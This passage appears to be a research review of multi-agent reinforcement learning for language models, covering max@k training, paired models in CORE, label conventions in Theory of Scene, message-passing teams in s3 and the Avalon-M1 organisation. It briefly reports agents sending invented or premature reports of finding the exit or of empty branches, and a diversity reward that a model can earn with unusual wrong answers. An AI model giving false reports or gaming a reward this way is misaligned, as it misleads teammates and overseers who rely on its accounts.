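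When answers are scored on a scale instead of pass or fail, the matching objective is *max@k*, the expected best score among $k$ attempts. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate it with a policy that draws a number from a bell curve of width 0.1 and earns the number's square, or nothing if the number is above 1. With one attempt, the best policy centers the curve well below 1 to avoid overshooting. With more attempts, it centers the curve closer to 1, because only one attempt has to land just below 1. Max@$k$ makes the copies take more risk here, but they all still draw from the same curve instead of dividing the work.

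The credit Walder and Karkhanis use is never negative, so it leaves noise that a baseline could remove. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) subtract from each answer's credit the average credit the other answers would have received if that answer had not been in the batch. The credits in every batch then add up to zero. On a Llama model with three billion parameters, this cut the variance of the gradient by 77% on average. Success within 256 attempts, averaged over five mathematics tests, rose by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on a larger one trained for mathematics.

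Reweighting cannot help when every sampled answer to a problem fails, because the answers all have the same score and the update is zero. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters on problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. Raising $k$ lowered both the share of problems solved within eight attempts and the average success of single attempts. They argue that crediting wrong answers shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers, which slows learning when right answers are scarce. Starting some attempts from the opening lines of a human solution worked better. The ARC puzzles were probably less difficult for the model trained on them, since it solved some even with ordinary training.

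Training for several attempts also does not stop solutions to a single problem from becoming less varied. MaxRL, one of the algorithms that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested, combines the objectives for several numbers of attempts, but variety still fell in at least four of the five domains. In the two-method example, two runs still cannot beat 76% unless something makes them differ.

### Different models and different labels

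Using different models is one way to make agents differ. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that each model favours different solutions, so a mix of answers from two models covers more solutions than the same number of answers from one.

Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, derive how much a second model can add. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates of the weaker and the stronger model, and $p_{12}$ the probability that both solve the same problem. At least one of them succeeds with probability $p_1+p_2-p_{12}$. The gain over the stronger model alone is $p_1-p_{12}$, the probability that the weaker model succeeds and the stronger one fails. This gain is 0.4, the most that these success rates allow, if one model always uses method A and the other always uses B, and zero if both always use A.

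Mishra and colleagues train two small models together in two rounds. In the first, each model answers a problem twice. If any answer is correct, the trainer turns the reasoning behind it into a hint that leaves out the final answer. In the second round, each model tries again, usually with the hint, and a model that failed before and now succeeds gets a bonus. The trainer also rewards reasoning that differs from the other attempts in wording and mathematical operations.

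The bonus and the diversity reward act on different parts of the formula. If the weaker model learns to solve a problem that the stronger one already solves, $p_1$ and $p_{12}$ rise by the same amount and the team's success on that problem does not change. The bonus can help the team only if what the weaker model learns also helps it solve problems that neither model could solve before. The diversity reward targets the overlap, but a model can also earn it by giving an unusual wrong answer.

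After training on at most 1,000 examples, a pair of models with three and four billion parameters solved 99.5% of a set of school mathematics problems and 92.1% of a harder set. Models trained individually solved 82.5% and 74.8%. The pair's scores count a problem as solved if either model solves it, so a user with no way to check the answers would still have to choose between them. In a test of three models on competition problems, a majority vote scored 81.2%, close to the 82.6% that perfect selection would have scored.

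Copies of one model can also divide the work if they have different labels and agree on what the labels mean. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that must clear eight targets within ten steps without sending messages. Some targets count only if exactly one agent picks them, and others only if both pick them in the same step. The agents run the same model with the same prompt, except for one line that labels one the leader and the other the follower.

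If the agents ignore this line and share one probability distribution, they pick different targets with probability at most $7/8$ when eight are left. To clear all eight in the minimum of four steps, they must avoid a collision at every step, which happens with probability at most $\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12\approx27\%$. Changing the prompt or sampling temperature cannot raise this limit as long as the agents' distributions are the same.

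The labels alone did not help. When the model always chose its most likely action, no pair finished a task that required dividing the targets, with or without the labels. Yuan and colleagues then asked each agent to predict what its teammate would do and respond to that prediction. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to pick the same target, but only about 30% when they had to divide the targets.

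The paper's own method changes only the prompt. Each agent first works out whether a target needs both agents together, one agent alone, or one agent after the other. It then divides the work for the whole team and takes the share assigned to its label. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agents cleared every target.

| Method | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
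|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the scene, then act | 40.7 | 96.7 | 56.7 |
| Predict the teammate, then respond | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 |

The mixed tasks in the last column are hard for any method that only makes agents more different or more alike, because the same two agents have to split up at one moment and meet at the next. Removing the step that classifies the targets lowered success on these tasks to 18%. The prompt in effect supplies the convention that a pair of learners would otherwise have to discover, and the prompt needs a fixed label for each agent.

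### Copies that can send messages

Messages let agents divide the work without fixed labels. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained four copies of a small model, with no leader and no roles, to search for an exit together. The trainer draws their names at random for every episode, so they cannot learn a convention such as "agent 1 takes the first door". Each agent explores its own copy of the same maze and can send text to one teammate or to all of them. Teammates see a notice when a message arrives and decide whether to read it.

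The maze is a tree in which every junction has three doors, a corridor of ten moves separates one junction from the next, and one of the 27 rooms at the far end is the exit. A complete search can take 780 moves, usually more than a single agent can make within its limit of 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The researchers listed each room's doors in the same order for every agent, because a different order for each agent would have spread the team out without any learning.

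The team's reward is

$$R = S\,(1-0.25\,c),$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the exit and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the fraction of its total token allowance that the team used. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875. Additional agents raise the reward only if they make success more likely or quicker.

Eight teams attempt each maze. The trainer subtracts the eight teams' average reward from each team's reward and divides by their standard deviation. This is the advantage for every token the team wrote, including messages between agents. An agent that only repeated a teammate's route therefore gets as much credit as the one that found the exit. Comparing whole teams still gives a useful signal, because habits common to successful and failed teams cancel out on average. Giving each agent a separate signal made no clear difference in Ben-Gal and Tong's teams of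 three, so sharing one advantage across the team may do little harm at this size.

Before reinforcement learning, the copies imitated scripted explorers in smaller mazes. These explorers announce which branch they are taking, report empty branches, and avoid branches that a teammate has claimed or reported. A comparison model imitated the same explorers without messages, then trained alone with the same number of attempts and the same allowance per agent. The table gives success rates for four agents on 32 new mazes.

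| Condition | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, team reward | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Messages, each agent rewarded for its own success | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| No messages, team reward | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Trained alone, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Messages, team reward, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Trained alone, no demonstrations, best of four | 12.0% | 15.1% |

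Removing the messages lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. Without messages, agents tended to take the first door listed. When the exit lay behind the third door at the first junction, their success rate rose only from 45% to 52% over training. Teams with messages did about equally well wherever the exit was, and the overlap between the rooms their members visited was nearly half that of teams without messages.

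The silent team is a weak baseline, though. It started from the model that had learned to divide the maze by sending messages, then lost the ability to send them. It did worse than four agents that had trained alone, whose first moves happened to be spread almost evenly over the three doors. The gain from messages over agents trained alone is 9 points with four agents, which is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents the gain is about 7 points and remains significant. From eight agents on, independent search succeeds almost every time and the advantage disappears.

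A team reward should in principle move silent copies towards trying the doors evenly, since that works better than all starting at the same one. In this experiment, however, 200 updates hardly changed their success. In a more extreme case, shown in the last two rows of the table, teams that could send messages but had not seen the demonstrations took the first door on 99.9% of their first moves. They solved 28% of the mazes with the exit behind that door and 0.3% of those with the exit behind the third. Their early messages often contained invented reports that someone had found the exit.

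Most of the skill in dividing the maze therefore came from the scripts. Reinforcement learning added 4.7 points, and the trained agents still used the two kinds of message they had learned from the scripts.

Even trained agents cannot avoid collisions at the start, because all four announce a door before reading anything. About 40% of these first claims duplicated a teammate's, as expected from four independent random choices among three doors. Later claims duplicated a teammate's only 14% of the time. The agents break the symmetry by chance and then use messages to coordinate, much as Patil and colleagues' agents do by broadcasting random numbers.

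Messages also create a new way to fail, since a false report can turn the whole team away from the branch with the exit. Agents that had visited every room of a branch never reported it wrongly. When an agent declared a branch empty after seeing at most half of it, the branch contained the exit 13% of the time. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

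### When each agent holds part of the answer

Rewarding each agent for its own success worked as well as the team reward in the maze. Jha and colleagues explain this by noting that any agent can reach the exit alone, so teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. This accounts for why agents read messages, but it accounts less well for why they send them. Announcing a branch may keep rivals away from it, but reporting an empty branch mainly helps the others, and only the first agent to reach the exit is rewarded. The demonstrations had taught the agents to send reports, and the short training that followed may not have removed the habit.

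In the second task, no agent can succeed alone. Each of four agents receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any of them submits all four numbers in order. An even smaller model learned the task without demonstrations, starting from a success rate of 1.6%.

| Training | Success rate with four agents |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 93% |
| Imitating the team's own successful attempts | 35% |
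| Each agent rewarded for its own correct list | 13% |

With the team reward, agents stopped having scattered conversations and learned to each broadcast their number once, before reading anything. Identical behaviour is right for this task. Early in training, the few teams that already broadcast this way succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged private messages on the same problem, so the comparison between teams reinforced broadcasting.

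Under individual rewards, more and more agents waited for the others to send first, and many never sent anything. Late in training, silent agents submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, although silence made the team less likely to succeed. The agents' interests conflict because an agent gains nothing by giving away its own number. Individual rewards did no harm in the maze, where the agents' interests largely agree.

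The routine also transferred to larger teams. With eight agents, twice the number in training, training on the team reward gave more than twenty times the success rate of imitation. With sixteen, every method performed poorly, because each agent has to collect fifteen messages correctly and small errors add up. If each message got through with probability 0.95, an agent would have the full list 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen.

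These results come from two artificial tasks and models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each condition only once. They repeated the final tests with six random seeds, but these repeats don't show how much results vary between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain the gap between 93% and 13%, but it could explain the gain of a few points over independent search.

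### One model in every role

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters, to run a whole organisation. One copy acts as chief executive, receiving the task, hiring up to eight specialists and writing each one's job description. All the copies share one set of weights and, as in s3, one advantage for the whole team. They differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done so far. A time limit during training makes parallel work worthwhile.

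At the start of training, 71% of the organisations' opening plans gave each specialist a component to build. That share fell to 36% as training went on, while the share of plans that separated building, testing and reviewing rose from 22% to 49%.

An organisation of eight specialist agents scored 39.0% on a set of olympiad-level proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent using the same model. Its average advantage over 16 benchmarks was 3.6 points, and much of this came from using more computation. A single agent allowed as many tokens as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain, and eight independent attempts followed by a selection step reached similar average scores. However, the researchers estimated that the organisation was about three times as fast as that single agent and nearly twice as fast as the independent attempts.

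Unlike Jha and colleagues, Zarov and colleagues did not train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the benefit of learning as a team is less certain. Gains were largest on knowledge work that the agents could split up, and the programming benchmarks showed no gains. When the researchers put two other models into the same organisation without this training, each scored lower than it did alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.
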